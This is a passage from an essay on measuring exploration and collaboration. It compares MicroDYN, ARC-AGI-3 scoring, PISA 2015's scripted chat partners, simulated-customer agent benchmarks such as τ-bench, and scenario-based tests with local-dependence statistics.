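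The table shows four rounds of exploration in the invented system. Both outputs start at 100, and the examinee presses the reset button before each round.

| Round | A | B | Change in Y | Change in Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs changed | 2 | 2 | +14 | +20 |
| Only A changed | 2 | 0 | +8 | +10 |
| Only B changed | 0 | 2 | +6 | +20 |
| Nothing changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 |

An examinee who tries only the first round cannot tell how much of the rise in Y came from A and how much from B, because their effects are confounded. Doubling both inputs wouldn't separate the effects, since A and B would still change together.

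By changing one input at a time, she finds that Y rises by 4 per unit of A and 3 per unit of B. Z rises by 10 even in the round with both inputs at zero, so she has to subtract that drift to find the inputs' effects on Z. B adds 5 per unit and A has no effect, though without the subtraction A would seem to add 5 per unit.

If the targets are 118 for Y and 120 for Z, setting A to 3 and B to 2 reaches both in one round. An examinee who skipped the round with no change would expect those settings to bring Z to 135, so she would reject them.

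### Finding the strategy in a log

Psychologists call this strategy "vary one thing at a time", or VOTAT. The log contains the input values for every round, so a short program can look for the strategy. For each input, the program looks for a round in which that input was above zero and all the others were at zero. It also looks for a round in which every input was at zero. Funke's scoring rule gives full credit for exploration if all these rounds are present, partial credit if only the all-zero round is missing, and none otherwise.

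| Student | Rounds tried (A, B) | Credit for exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) | Full |
| 2 | (2, 0), (0, 2) | Partial |
| 3 | (2, 2), (4, 4), (3, 1) | None |

A diagram gets full credit if its model is correct, partial credit if it has one error and none if it has more. Student 2 would probably make two errors, drawing a false arrow from A to Z and leaving out Z's own growth. One missing round would therefore lower her exploration score and also reduce her diagram score to zero. Scores from different phases of the same task are locally dependent, and MicroDYN gains independence only between systems.

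The program also has to define "one at a time". A student who sets the inputs to (0, 2) and then to (2, 2) isolates the effect of A, but a strict rule would not count this because B was never at zero while A changed. Comparing each round with the others would detect it. A student who presses the button by accident before touching the inputs gets credit for a round with no change, although she may learn nothing from it.

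### What the scores predict

In a pilot study with 50 participants and 15 systems, Greiff and Funke found that systems were much harder when one output affected another. People tended to mistake such an effect for an input acting on several outputs at once. Adding variables that did nothing also made systems harder, but systems with four effects were no harder than systems with two. The accuracy of a person's diagram barely predicted how close the person got to the targets when controlling the system (a correlation of 0.15).

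Greiff and colleagues then tested whether exploring, drawing the model and reaching the targets reflect three separate abilities. A statistical model with three dimensions fitted the data from 114 students and from a second sample of 140. They rated the reliability of all three scores as excellent. This is an improvement on testing people with a single simulated town, but, as with the Packet Tracer exam, the scores don't show how someone would do on a different kind of problem.

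The score for drawing the model predicted school grades, but the control score and the exploration score, the only one taken from process data, did not. Exploration may matter for grades only through what the student learns from it, which the drawing score already measures. The samples were also small, and with 140 students a correlation must reach about 0.17 to be statistically significant.

It is less certain whether MicroDYN measures something that ordinary reasoning tests miss. Dörner and Funke credit it with a small improvement over reasoning tests in predicting grades. *The Impact of Symmetry* reports later studies that used a broader set of intelligence measures and found no such improvement. If that holds, a school that already had scores from a broad intelligence test would gain little by using MicroDYN to predict grades. It could still use the logs to see which students need to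 learn how to run a controlled experiment.

The largest use of such tasks was in PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, which tested problem solving in more than 40 countries in 2012. In its Climate Control item, students had to find out how three unlabeled controls on an air conditioner affected temperature and humidity. Greiff, Wüstenberg and Avvisati (2015), in *Computer-generated log-file analyses as a window into students' minds?*, searched the logs for students who varied one control at a time and found that using this strategy was strongly related to overall performance. The logs don't show whether the strategy improves performance or able students are more likely to know it. To test this, researchers would have to teach the strategy to a randomly chosen group and see whether their scores also rise on other kinds of problem.

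Logs from the same survey have also helped explain gaps between groups. In *Using process data to explain group differences* (2020), measures of how students interacted with the tasks fully accounted for the difference between girls and boys across the countries studied, but not for the difference between students with and without a migration background. The logs would therefore give teachers something specific to work on for the gender difference, but not for the migration difference.

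### Whether small systems are complex enough

Funke helped create MicroDYN and later became one of its critics. He and Dörner, who had worked on Lohhausen, argue that the field narrowed its subject to suit its tests. They say that complex problems have many interacting variables, change over time, have partly hidden workings and involve choices between conflicting goals. A system of three to five variables with linear equations has these features only weakly. Its behavior is completely predictable, and a single strategy solves it.

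Dörner and Funke doubt that a business manager could solve real problems by varying one thing at a time. A manager cannot start over, the market changes during the experiment, and each trial costs money. They also describe how people overwhelmed by a complex situation act hastily, take bigger risks, test their ideas less and cling to them more. A three-minute task about an imaginary perfume is unlikely to produce any of this. Dörner and Funke repeat a warning that minimal complex systems may become "minimal valid systems", and would prefer to call the skill "dynamic problem solving", the label Greiff and colleagues used in 2012.

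Dörner and Funke expect that if a single strategy solves every task, learning curves will be steep and examinees will soon work by routine. In the 2008 pilot, people improved by less than half a standard deviation over 15 systems. This is some evidence that they did not quickly settle into a routine, but the average gain could also be small because some people knew the strategy from the start and others never found it.

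Greiff and Martin (2014), in *What you see is what you (don't) get*, answer an earlier version of Funke's argument by distinguishing the ability from the instruments that measure it. On this view, the limits of linear equations are limits of one instrument, and test makers can add others. Funke's own 2011 talk paired MicroDYN with a sister test, MicroFIN, whose systems jump between separate states, as a ticket machine does. A second, practical reply is that PISA needed a large pool of tasks that fit into the school timetable, which rules out simulated towns that take ten hours. Dörner and Funke accept that testers may cut complexity to a minimum for measurement, but they object to treating the result as a study of how people cope with complexity.

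Schoppek, Kluge and colleagues (2018), in *Complex Problem Solving Beyond the Psychometric Approach*, describe MicroDYN as the field's standard of comparison, while noting that not all researchers accept it. Much of the disagreement is about what MicroDYN scores show. MicroDYN seems a reasonable test of whether someone can work out an unfamiliar device by experimenting on it, but a good score is weak evidence that the same person could run a town. A study could test the larger claim by giving the same people MicroDYN, an intelligence test and several large simulations, and checking whether MicroDYN scores improve on the intelligence test's predictions of simulation performance. It would need several simulations because the score from one would be unreliable, and at ten hours each they would make the study expensive.

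This trade-off is less severe for AI agents. An agent doesn't get tired or have to fit a school timetable, so an evaluator can run it through twenty simulated towns if someone has built them and the budget covers the computing.

### ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, sets AI agents a similar problem. It contains 135 small games, and nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game displays a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys, an undo action and the ability to click on any cell. The designers avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that outside knowledge helps as little as possible. Each game starts with an easy level that acts as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from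 earlier ones.

About ten members of the public tried each candidate game without having seen it before, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and does not mean that a typical person solves all of them. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

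The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline. For each level, the foundation ranks the first-time players who completed it by how few actions they took, and the median player's count becomes the baseline h. If the agent completes the level in a actions, its level score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

Only actions that affect the game count. The agent can reason or run its own calculations for as long as it likes. With a baseline of 20 actions, the formula gives these scores:

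| Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, with each level weighted by its number. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions, and an agent takes 20, 25, 40 and 60 actions on the first four and fails the fifth. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.11) / 15, or about 23%. An agent that matched the baseline on the first four levels and failed the fifth would score 67%.

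momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a forum post, complains that this comes close to a yes-or-no test of matching human performance. That is too strong, since an agent that needs 25% more actions than the baseline still gets 64% for the level. But the score does fall steeply below the human level and hardly rises above it. An agent that finishes in 18 actions gets the same 1.15 as one that finishes in 2. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a harness on the public games, reports total actions beside the official score to separate runs that the score treats as equal.

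The foundation relaxed the rules after previewing the games. Before that, the baseline was the second-best player and the cap was 1.00. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route, so a tight baseline partly rewarded luck.

At release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the official leaderboard, 0.5%. In a variant of one public game, however, a specially built harness raised its score from 0% to 97%.

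### Whether its logs could show good exploration

ARC-AGI-3 and MicroDYN both require exploration, but they collect different evidence about it.

| | MicroDYN | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stated for each phase | Player must discover it |
| Exploration | Separate phase with its own score | Part of the same action count as everything else |
| Evidence of understanding | The examinee's diagram | None apart from play |
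| Cost of a test that changes nothing | A few seconds | One action, which lowers the score |

Because all actions go into a single count, an agent that checks an idea before relying on it can score lower on a level than one that guesses correctly. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) notes that a reset also counts as an action and restarts only the current level.

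The weights soften this penalty, because an agent can do much of its exploring on the first level, which counts less than later levels. In a five-level game, an otherwise perfect agent that takes four times the baseline number of actions loses about 6 percentage points if it does so on level 1 and about 31 if it does so on level 5. Early exploration that helps on later levels therefore lowers the score only slightly, but the loss is larger when a late level introduces something new that the agent has to explore.

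The logs contain much more than the score uses. The foundation has published step-by-step replays of all 342 human attempts, and its checking software maps each game as a graph of states joined by actions. With these, an analyst could score exploration directly. An action would count as wasted if the player had already tried it in the same state, including the game's hidden variables as well as the visible grid. The analyst could also count how many actions a player takes before trying each control once, and measure how directly the player heads for the goal after the last new discovery. The human replays would show which of these measures distinguish people who finished a game from people who got stuck.

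The replays can't show what a player believed, and ARC-AGI-3 has no equivalent of MicroDYN's diagram. Asking a person to write down the rules after each level would interrupt play and might change it. With an AI agent, the evaluator can copy the run at that point, question the copy and let the original continue undisturbed.

Another approach is to measure performance with and without the need to explore. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text-based games, compares a language model's progress when it must discover the rules by acting with its progress when it is given them. The difference estimates how much having to discover the rules reduces progress. An evaluator could do something similar in ARC-AGI-3 by letting an agent replay a level it has just completed. If it needed 60 actions the first time and 22 the second, it used about 38 of the first 60 to find out how the level works.

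*DiG-bench* also tested how much of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty comes from reading a grid. It rewrote five of the public games as short text strings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test at release, cleared every level. The text versions could not reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently. Even so, the contrast suggests that a low official score may partly reflect trouble reading the display, which would be construct-irrelevant variance if the score is meant to measure exploration. The foundation argues, from results with hand-built harnesses, that perception is not what limits the models.

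An evaluator could also give agents MicroDYN tasks. Software can generate any number of new systems, and a limit on rounds could replace the time limit. The scoring rule for exploration would need to change. Student 3 got no credit because she never varied one input at a time, but her three rounds contain everything needed to work out the system. Each output has three unknowns (the effect of A, the effect of B and the drift), and three rounds give three equations. The rule makes sense for people, since few could solve these equations in their heads in three minutes, but an agent that can run code would solve them at once. A fairer observable for such an agent is whether its rounds provide enough information to solve the equations. Under that rule, Student 3 would get full credit, and an agent that tried (2, 2), (4, 4) and (6, 6) would get none.

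## PISA 2015 and computer agents as test partners

In the 2012 PISA survey, students explored unfamiliar devices alone. For 2015, the OECD added a test of collaborative problem solving, in which each student worked with teammates through an on-screen chat. About 125,000 students in 52 countries and economies took it, according to ACER, an Australian education research organization. The teammates were computer programs that followed a script and did not use a language model.

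### Why the partners follow a script

In a test of collaboration, the partner's behavior affects the result. If a strong student solves a problem 90% of the time with a good partner and 60% with a poor one, and an average student solves it 75% and 45% of the time, the strong student with the poor partner will look worse than the average student with the good one. To separate students' skill from the luck of their pairing, testers would have to give every student several partners, which takes more time than a school can usually spare.

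A script removes this problem because every student meets the same partners, who make the same remarks at the same points. The designers can also make a partner disagree or ignore the plan at a chosen moment. Two real classmates might finish a task without disagreeing, and the tester would not learn how either handles disagreement.

### Twelve skills and a menu of replies

According to the OECD's *CPS Xandar scoring guide*, the test measures twelve skills. Each combines one of the four problem-solving processes from the 2012 survey with one of three collaborative abilities.

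| Process | Shared understanding | Taking action | Team organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Find out what teammates think and can do | Find out what kind of teamwork the problem needs | Understand the roles |
| Representing | Agree on what the problem means | Identify the tasks | Describe roles and rules |
| Planning and executing | Tell teammates about actions | Carry out plans | Follow the rules and prompt others to do so |
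| Monitoring | Check and repair shared understanding | Check results | Give feedback and adapt roles |

At each step, students choose a chat reply from a short menu instead of typing one, or click something in the task area beside the chat, and the software compares the choice with a key. Each item gives evidence about one, or occasionally more, of the twelve skills, but PISA reports a single overall score. The average on its scale is 500, and about two thirds of students score between 400 and 600.

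### The Xandar contest, item by item

The OECD has released only one unit in full. In it, the student, Alice and Zach take part in a quiz contest about the geography, people and economy of Xandar, an invented country. The table paraphrases the unit's twelve items in order, and the last column gives each item's difficulty on the PISA scale.

| Situation | Choice that earns credit | Skill | Difficulty |
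|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions say to join the chat | Click the chat button and nothing else | Follow the rules | 314 |
| The team has to decide how to begin | Suggest discussing strategy first | Tell teammates about actions | 502 |
| The team discusses how to win | Ask for a good way to do it | Agree on what the problem means | 471 |
| The team still has no plan | Propose dividing up the questions | Agree on what the problem means | 524 |
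| The team likes the idea of dividing the work | Suggest one subject each | Describe roles | 434 |
| Alice and Zach want the same subject | Ask each of them why | Find out what teammates think | 598 |
| Alice has said that she reads about people | Suggest that she take it, and ask Zach if he agrees | Describe roles | 381 |
| One subject is left and time is short | Say "I'll take Geography" | Describe roles | 537 |
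| The game begins | Click on Geography | Follow the rules | 357 |
| Somebody has already answered a geography question | Remind the team to keep to the chosen subjects | Repair shared understanding | 992 |
| A teammate asks how the team is doing | Say that all is well except for Economy | Check results | 730 |
| Zach has no correct answers yet | Encourage him and offer help later | Adapt roles | 593 |

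The script also includes rescue points so that the first five items end with the team agreeing on one subject per member, even if the student made poor choices.

Friendliness alone does not earn credit. In the third item, one uncredited reply cheerfully agrees that the fastest team wins, which sounds cooperative but doesn't help the team make a plan. Two credited replies, in which the student claims Geography or tells the others to keep to their own subjects, help the team but sound rather blunt. The OECD gives their uncollaborative tone as one reason why those two items are harder.

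The item rated 992 is one of the hardest in the assessment. The student has to notice a new checkmark on the scorecard while following the chat, realize it breaks the agreement, and object. A student could miss the checkmark by paying too little attention to the team or by looking at the wrong part of the screen, and would get the same score either way. The answer key is also open to dispute, since a team racing to finish might welcome the extra answer.

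Eleven of the twelve items in Xandar concern shared understanding or team organization, and one concerns taking action, so a score from Xandar alone would be little evidence of whether a student carries out plans. The other units presumably include more items on taking action, because the OECD developed the assessment as a whole to cover all twelve skills.

### Replacing the computer partners with classmates

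Herborn and colleagues (2020), in *The assessment of collaborative problem solving in PISA 2015*, tested whether the computer partners changed the results. They obtained the original tasks from the OECD and replaced the computer partners with real students in classroom tests. The interface stayed nearly the same, and students knew whether they were working with people or programs. The human partners had more freedom than the scripted ones but still chose from preset replies.

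The researchers tested 386 students and found no significant difference in accuracy between working with a person and working with a computer agent, although students took more actions with a person. They may have been more engaged, or human partners may have been less predictable and needed more replies.

Finding no significant difference does not prove that the two versions are equivalent. If half the students had worked with each kind of partner, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.29 standard deviations, or roughly 29 points on the PISA scale. It could easily have missed a smaller gap, and even 20 points would matter when comparing countries.

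The study also varied only the partner, and both groups chose their replies from menus, so it cannot show whether students who pick good replies would also think of them. Hao and others at ETS have instead had pairs of people type freely to each other while working on a simulated science task. This gives evidence of what people actually say, but somebody has to classify every message, and the result again depends on the partner.

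### Whether choosing a reply is collaborating

Teachers' and workers' organizations objected to the scripted partners when the results came out. Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, wrote in *PISA adds a new dimension to its assessment results* that replacing a human partner with a computer was a cause for concern, though it accepted that people increasingly work with computer agents. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, made the same complaint in similar words and added that the programs' responses were entirely predictable.

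The computer agents are scripted to make them predictable, which helps the test compare students fairly, so their predictability is a weak objection. Having students choose their replies from a menu is a more serious problem, because recognizing a sensible reply is easier than producing one, especially with an annoying teammate. A student may also pick the tactful option because it is obviously what the tester wants, but lose her temper in a real group.

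PISA scores seem to be good evidence that students know what would help a team. They are weaker evidence of what the students would do, and I would not want an employer to use these scores to choose between two applicants. The decision not to use open chat is easier to defend when the scores are used to compare the averages of large groups, because open chat would have required scoring free text in all the languages of the survey.

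### Simulated customers for AI agents

PISA 2015 could script its computer agents because the student had only a few possible replies. An AI agent can type anything, and nobody can write a response in advance to everything it might type, so designers of agent benchmarks let a second language model play the other person.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for testing AI agents with simulated customers. The agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, with tools for reading and changing a database and a written policy to follow. The simulated customer gets an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, the instruction is to return a water bottle, exchange a pet bed and an office chair, choose whatever saves the most money, and be sad and brief. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. At the end, software checks that the database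 matches the one correct outcome and that the agent's messages contained the required information.

The benchmark also measures consistency with pass^k, the estimated chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts gets 0.75 for k = 1, 0.54 for k = 2 and 0.21 for k = 4. GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models in the original study, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

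The simulated customer words its messages differently each time, so pass^k reflects both the agent's own inconsistency and variation in what the customer says. That suits a claim about serving the public, but measuring the agent's consistency alone would require a customer that always says the same thing.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone-support domain in which the customer also has tools. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the simulated customer checks a simulated phone and reports what it shows, so the language model playing the customer has less room to make things up. The benchmark can also run without a customer, giving the agent a written ticket and control of every tool. Comparing the two modes separates difficulty communicating from difficulty solving the problem. Success was 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower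 for o4-mini when they had to work through a customer.

Newer benchmarks use simulated users to test agents on other kinds of work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) lists one in which the simulated user responds to an agent's code changes and another in which the user watches a shared workspace.

### Simulated and human customers compared

Two 2026 studies replaced the simulated customer with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of the shop tasks, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, three at each, from those the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to those it had solved in all five. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

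That overall gap is small, but there are larger gaps in both directions on particular groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, its success rate with Americans was 39.0%.

The result for the hardest tasks may partly reflect how the researchers chose them. An agent that can solve a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of these tasks would probably have looked easier in a second set of simulated runs too. Chance is a less likely explanation for the moderate tasks. The agent averaged 68% across all 115 shop tasks, so on a task it had solved three times in five, it should, if anything, do slightly better in a second set of runs.

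The simulation also predicted the agent's success less accurately for customers who spoke African American Vernacular English than for those who spoke Standard American English. The agent succeeded 39.4% of the time with the first group and 50.6% with the second. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's score on the full set from 67.0% to 75.9%, which could reverse the ranking of two similar agents tested with different simulators.

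Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested GPT-5.2 as the agent on all 165 shop and airline tasks, with 451 people and 31 simulators playing the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models, reaching 77.8%, and lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people. The researchers attribute the lower rates to those four models' trouble following complicated instructions.

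Differences in the logs may explain why simulated customers are usually easier to serve. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulators tended to give names, order numbers and dates at the start, while people waited for the agent to ask. People also complained more when things went wrong.

Making the simulator more human is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini what they had learned about real customers, some of its habits became more like the customers', but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reused human conversations from the same project and found that a simulator can sound human without producing human results. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer, one method of writing personas made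 the conversations hardest for a judge to tell from real ones, but its success rate differed from the human rate by 22 percentage points, compared with 9 points for the same model with no persona.

People and software also disagreed about what counts as success. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the people who had played the customer rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the software marked as failures. They rated as failures or only partly successful 33% of the conversations that it marked as successes. A customer may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids, so the database is better evidence than the customer's judgment of whether an agent follows company rules, but worse evidence of whether it satisfies customers.

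### When the simulated customer makes the mistake

A PISA partner makes only scripted mistakes. A language model in the same role can also make accidental ones, which may be counted against the agent being tested. Yao and colleagues (2024) examined 40 failures and traced 4 to typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions. *AURA* (2025) found that the simulated customer had strayed from its instructions in 11 of the 50 airline conversations checked.

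Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation for customer errors, and counted an error as critical if it made the task impossible.

| Domain | Conversations | Any customer error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telephone support | 50 | 16% | 6% |

Giving the customer a simulated phone seems to have reduced errors overall. The drop in critical errors, from 6 conversations to 3, is less certain because the counts are so small.

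Customer errors can also help the agent. In *ARGUS* (2026), between 48.1% and 60.6% of the successes with ordinary simulators came from conversations in which the customer had broken its rules, for example by revealing key information early or giving in when the agent struggled. With the framework's own simulator, the share was 33.6%. The agent might have succeeded in many of these conversations anyway, so these percentages don't measure how much the errors inflated scores. Still, a low failure rate doesn't prove that a simulator is sound. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which scores the customer separately, also found that the most common customer failure barely affected the agent's score.

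*AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports a more favorable result: reviewers found 4 wrong replies among 312 from a simulated user, an error rate of 1.3%. Some of the contrast comes from counting errors per reply rather than per conversation. If each conversation contained ten replies, each with an independent 1.3% chance of being wrong, about 12% of conversations would contain an error.

Better control of the simulator can greatly reduce its failures. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the ordinary simulator failed in 137 of 500 workflows, while an improved method failed in 34. Half of the ordinary simulator's errors came from drifting from the goal, such as skipping a step or doing steps out of order.

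Another remedy is to detect bad conversations and run them again. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, checks for customer behavior that could spoil the score, such as hanging up in the same turn as giving the agent essential information. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search hospital databases, 41.8% of the reruns happened because the customer left out a necessary condition, and 19.5% because the customer ended the conversation too early. Discarding bad runs can bias the results, as with the Werewolf timeouts. An agent that asks confusing questions may itself cause the customer's mistakes.

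### Scripted, model-played and human partners

| | Scripted | Played by a language model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same behavior every time | Varies between runs and between models | Varies between people |
| Realism | Limited to what the designers foresaw | Fluent, but often too polite and helpful | Highest, though paid participants still play a role |
| Cost | Expensive to write, cheap to run | About 6 cents per conversation in *τ²-Bench* | About 10 minutes of a person's time |
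| Possible causes of a failure | The examinee or a flaw in the script | The examinee, the simulator or its instructions | The examinee, the partner or both |

At $12 an hour, ten minutes of a person's time costs $2, more than 30 times the price of the simulated customer. This explains why evaluators keep using simulators they know have faults.

The choice of partner affects both the score and the apparent cause of failure. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible.

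| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customer | Human customer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's tool use, but the human failures show a need to help customers who misunderstand the task or do only part of what they set out to do.

A test can have some of PISA's control without using its menus. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), simulated users make mistakes on a schedule while doing household and phone tasks, and the agent has to respond. To check that the mistakes were realistic, the designers examined 55 sessions in which people worked without help, and found 112 errors covering eight of the ten scheduled types. Because the schedule does not match how often people make each error, the test can show whether an agent notices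 a forgotten step, but not how many it would catch in a week of real use.

For claims about real customers, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain with people in place of the simulators. Evaluators would report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. A simulator that adds ten points to every agent's score doesn't change the ranking, but one that mainly helps agents that forget to ask questions could put the wrong agent first. The two 2026 studies with human customers don't show which kind of simulator is more common, since each relied mainly on a single agent.

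## Scenario tests, where one failure blocks the steps that follow

PISA's scripted partners also kept a student's early mistakes from spoiling the rest of the test. The partners brought the problem back to the same state however the student responded, so every student faced the same later decisions (OECD, *How does PISA measure students' ability to collaborate?*, 2017).

In any test built around a continuing story, one failure can block the steps that follow. A scenario-based test gives students a realistic job and asks a series of questions as the job goes on. A large example is the Technology and Engineering Literacy (TEL) test, part of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American students know and can do. Nearly 20,000 eighth graders took the first TEL test in 2014 (Loewus, 2014), and the 2018 sample was 15,400 (THE Journal, *8th Grade Girls Beat Boys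 in Engineering and Tech Tests*, 2019).

In Iguana Home, a 30-minute task from 2014, students learn what iguanas need and then work out how to fix a classroom iguana's habitat. Loewus reported that the TEL test aimed to find out how students go about solving a problem, and a task like this shows more of that process than a single question would.

### How an early mistake hides later skills

Suppose a task of this kind has five steps: read the cage's thermometer, decide what is wrong, choose a part, install it and check the result. One student misreads the thermometer, decides the cage is too hot and chooses a fan when the iguana needs a heater. She then installs the fan correctly and checks that it works. Another student can't decide what is wrong and hands in nothing for the later steps.

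A scorer that looks only at the finished cage gives both students zero. The first student's later work was good but based on a wrong reading. The second student never did the last three steps, so the tester has learned nothing about whether he can install a part. Marking those steps as failures would treat missing evidence as evidence of weakness. When one failure causes others, testers call it a cascading failure.

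Designers add rescue points, where the test puts a student who has failed back on track so that later steps can still be observed. The simplest kind supplies the right answer. For example, after the student commits to a diagnosis, the screen shows that the cage is too cold, and the student chooses which part to install.

In PISA 2015, a partner could do the same job within the story. *Complex Problem Solving in Assessments of Collaborative Problem Solving* (Graesser, Kuo and Liao, 2017) describes a unit called The Visit, in which a team plans an outing for students from abroad. The unit is a fixed series of short episodes, each giving one score for one of the twelve skills. An episode ends when a teammate proposes a decision and moves on, or when something happens, such as a visitor having to go home at once. The next episode then starts whatever the student said in the last one, so the test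 always collects evidence on every skill the designers planned to cover.

Both methods usually require the software to lock earlier steps so that students can't go back and copy in the answer they have just seen. But locking also prevents students from correcting their own mistakes if they notice them later.

Supplying an answer may also teach the student something. If the screen reveals that iguanas need a heat lamp, a student who did not know this can use it in the next three questions. A designer can sometimes avoid this by writing later questions that don't depend on earlier answers, such as one about a second cage whose fault the question states. TEL's designers wrote their questions so that a student who gets one wrong can still get the next ones right, according to NAEP's *About the TEL Assessment*.

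### Why linked answers count for less

Even with rescue points, answers within one scenario remain linked, which is another case of local dependence. A student who keeps a pet lizard, for example, will probably do better on every question about the iguana.

Ignoring the dependence between steps makes the tester too certain. In the circuit example from the background section, the apprentice's second action followed automatically from the first, so counting it as new evidence wrongly raised the estimated probability that the apprentice was skilled from 0.73 to 0.88. The error grows with the length of the chain and is worse for failures.

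| What happened | Belief if only the first action counts | Belief if all five count |
|---|---|---|
| First action taken, four more follow automatically | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| First action missed, four more become impossible | 0.22 | 0.002 |

In the second row, a single mistake makes the model almost sure that the apprentice is unskilled.

When answers are only partly linked, a standard formula gives the number of independent questions that n equally linked ones are worth:

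effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where r is the correlation that remains between any two of them after allowing for ability. With r = 0.2, ten questions about one scenario are worth about 3.6 independent questions, and twenty are worth only 4.2. Adding questions about the iguana soon stops helping, while adding a question about something else helps as much as ever.

NAEP's 2018 test combined 15 scenario tasks with 77 standalone questions, which the designers added to offset the links between steps within a task. Each student worked for an hour on part of this pool, and some got two sections of scenario tasks with no standalone questions. This is little evidence about any one student, but NAEP reports results for the nation.

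### Finding the links with Q3

Q3 is a check for local dependence that compares what two questions have in common with what the model expects. For each student i and question j, the tester calculates a residual, the difference between the actual score and the score that the student's estimated ability predicts:

d_ij = x_ij − P_j(θ_i)

Q3 for questions j and k is the correlation between their residuals across all students. If ability explains everything the two questions share, Q3 should be close to zero.

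In a hypothetical group of 100 learners with the same estimated ability, each has a 70% chance of setting a password correctly on a router and a 70% chance on a switch.

| Result | Expected if the two are independent | Invented data |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 49 | 60 |
| Only the router correct | 21 | 10 |
| Only the switch correct | 21 | 10 |
| Neither correct | 9 | 20 |

In the invented data, learners still get each password right 70% of the time, so checking one question at a time would not reveal a problem. But Q3 is 0.52, because learners tend to know the command for both devices or for neither.

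Rupp and colleagues found this pattern in the Packet Tracer exam. They generated artificial data from their fitted Bayesian network and compared Q3 for each pair of the 36 checks in the artificial and real data. In the graded group, 89 of the 630 pairs were more strongly linked in the real data. Many of these pairs, like the two passwords, checked the same operation on two devices.

The exam's scoring grouped checks by device. The team revised the model step by step, merging some groups and adding others that cut across devices, until almost none of the 89 mismatches remained. Some improvement was inevitable because they changed the model to fit what they had found. To avoid fitting chance patterns, they asked subject experts whether each change made sense. One expert said the original designers had considered links across devices but felt they had to organize the scoring either by device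 or by task.

### Models that allow for the links

A testlet is a group of questions that share something, such as a reading passage or a scenario. Levy recommends testlet models for cases in which that shared feature affects all the answers. The usual model adds one term to the formula for a correct answer:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j (θ_i + γ_is − b_j)))

Here θ_i is the student's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones. The new term, γ_is, is how much better or worse student i does on scenario s than her ability would predict. It averages zero across students.

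For a student of average ability and questions of average difficulty (θ = 0, b = 0, a = 1), γ has this effect:

| Student | γ | Chance on each question | Expected score on five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a pet lizard | +1 | 0.73 | 3.7 |
| No special advantage | 0 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Finds the topic off-putting | −1 | 0.27 | 1.3 |

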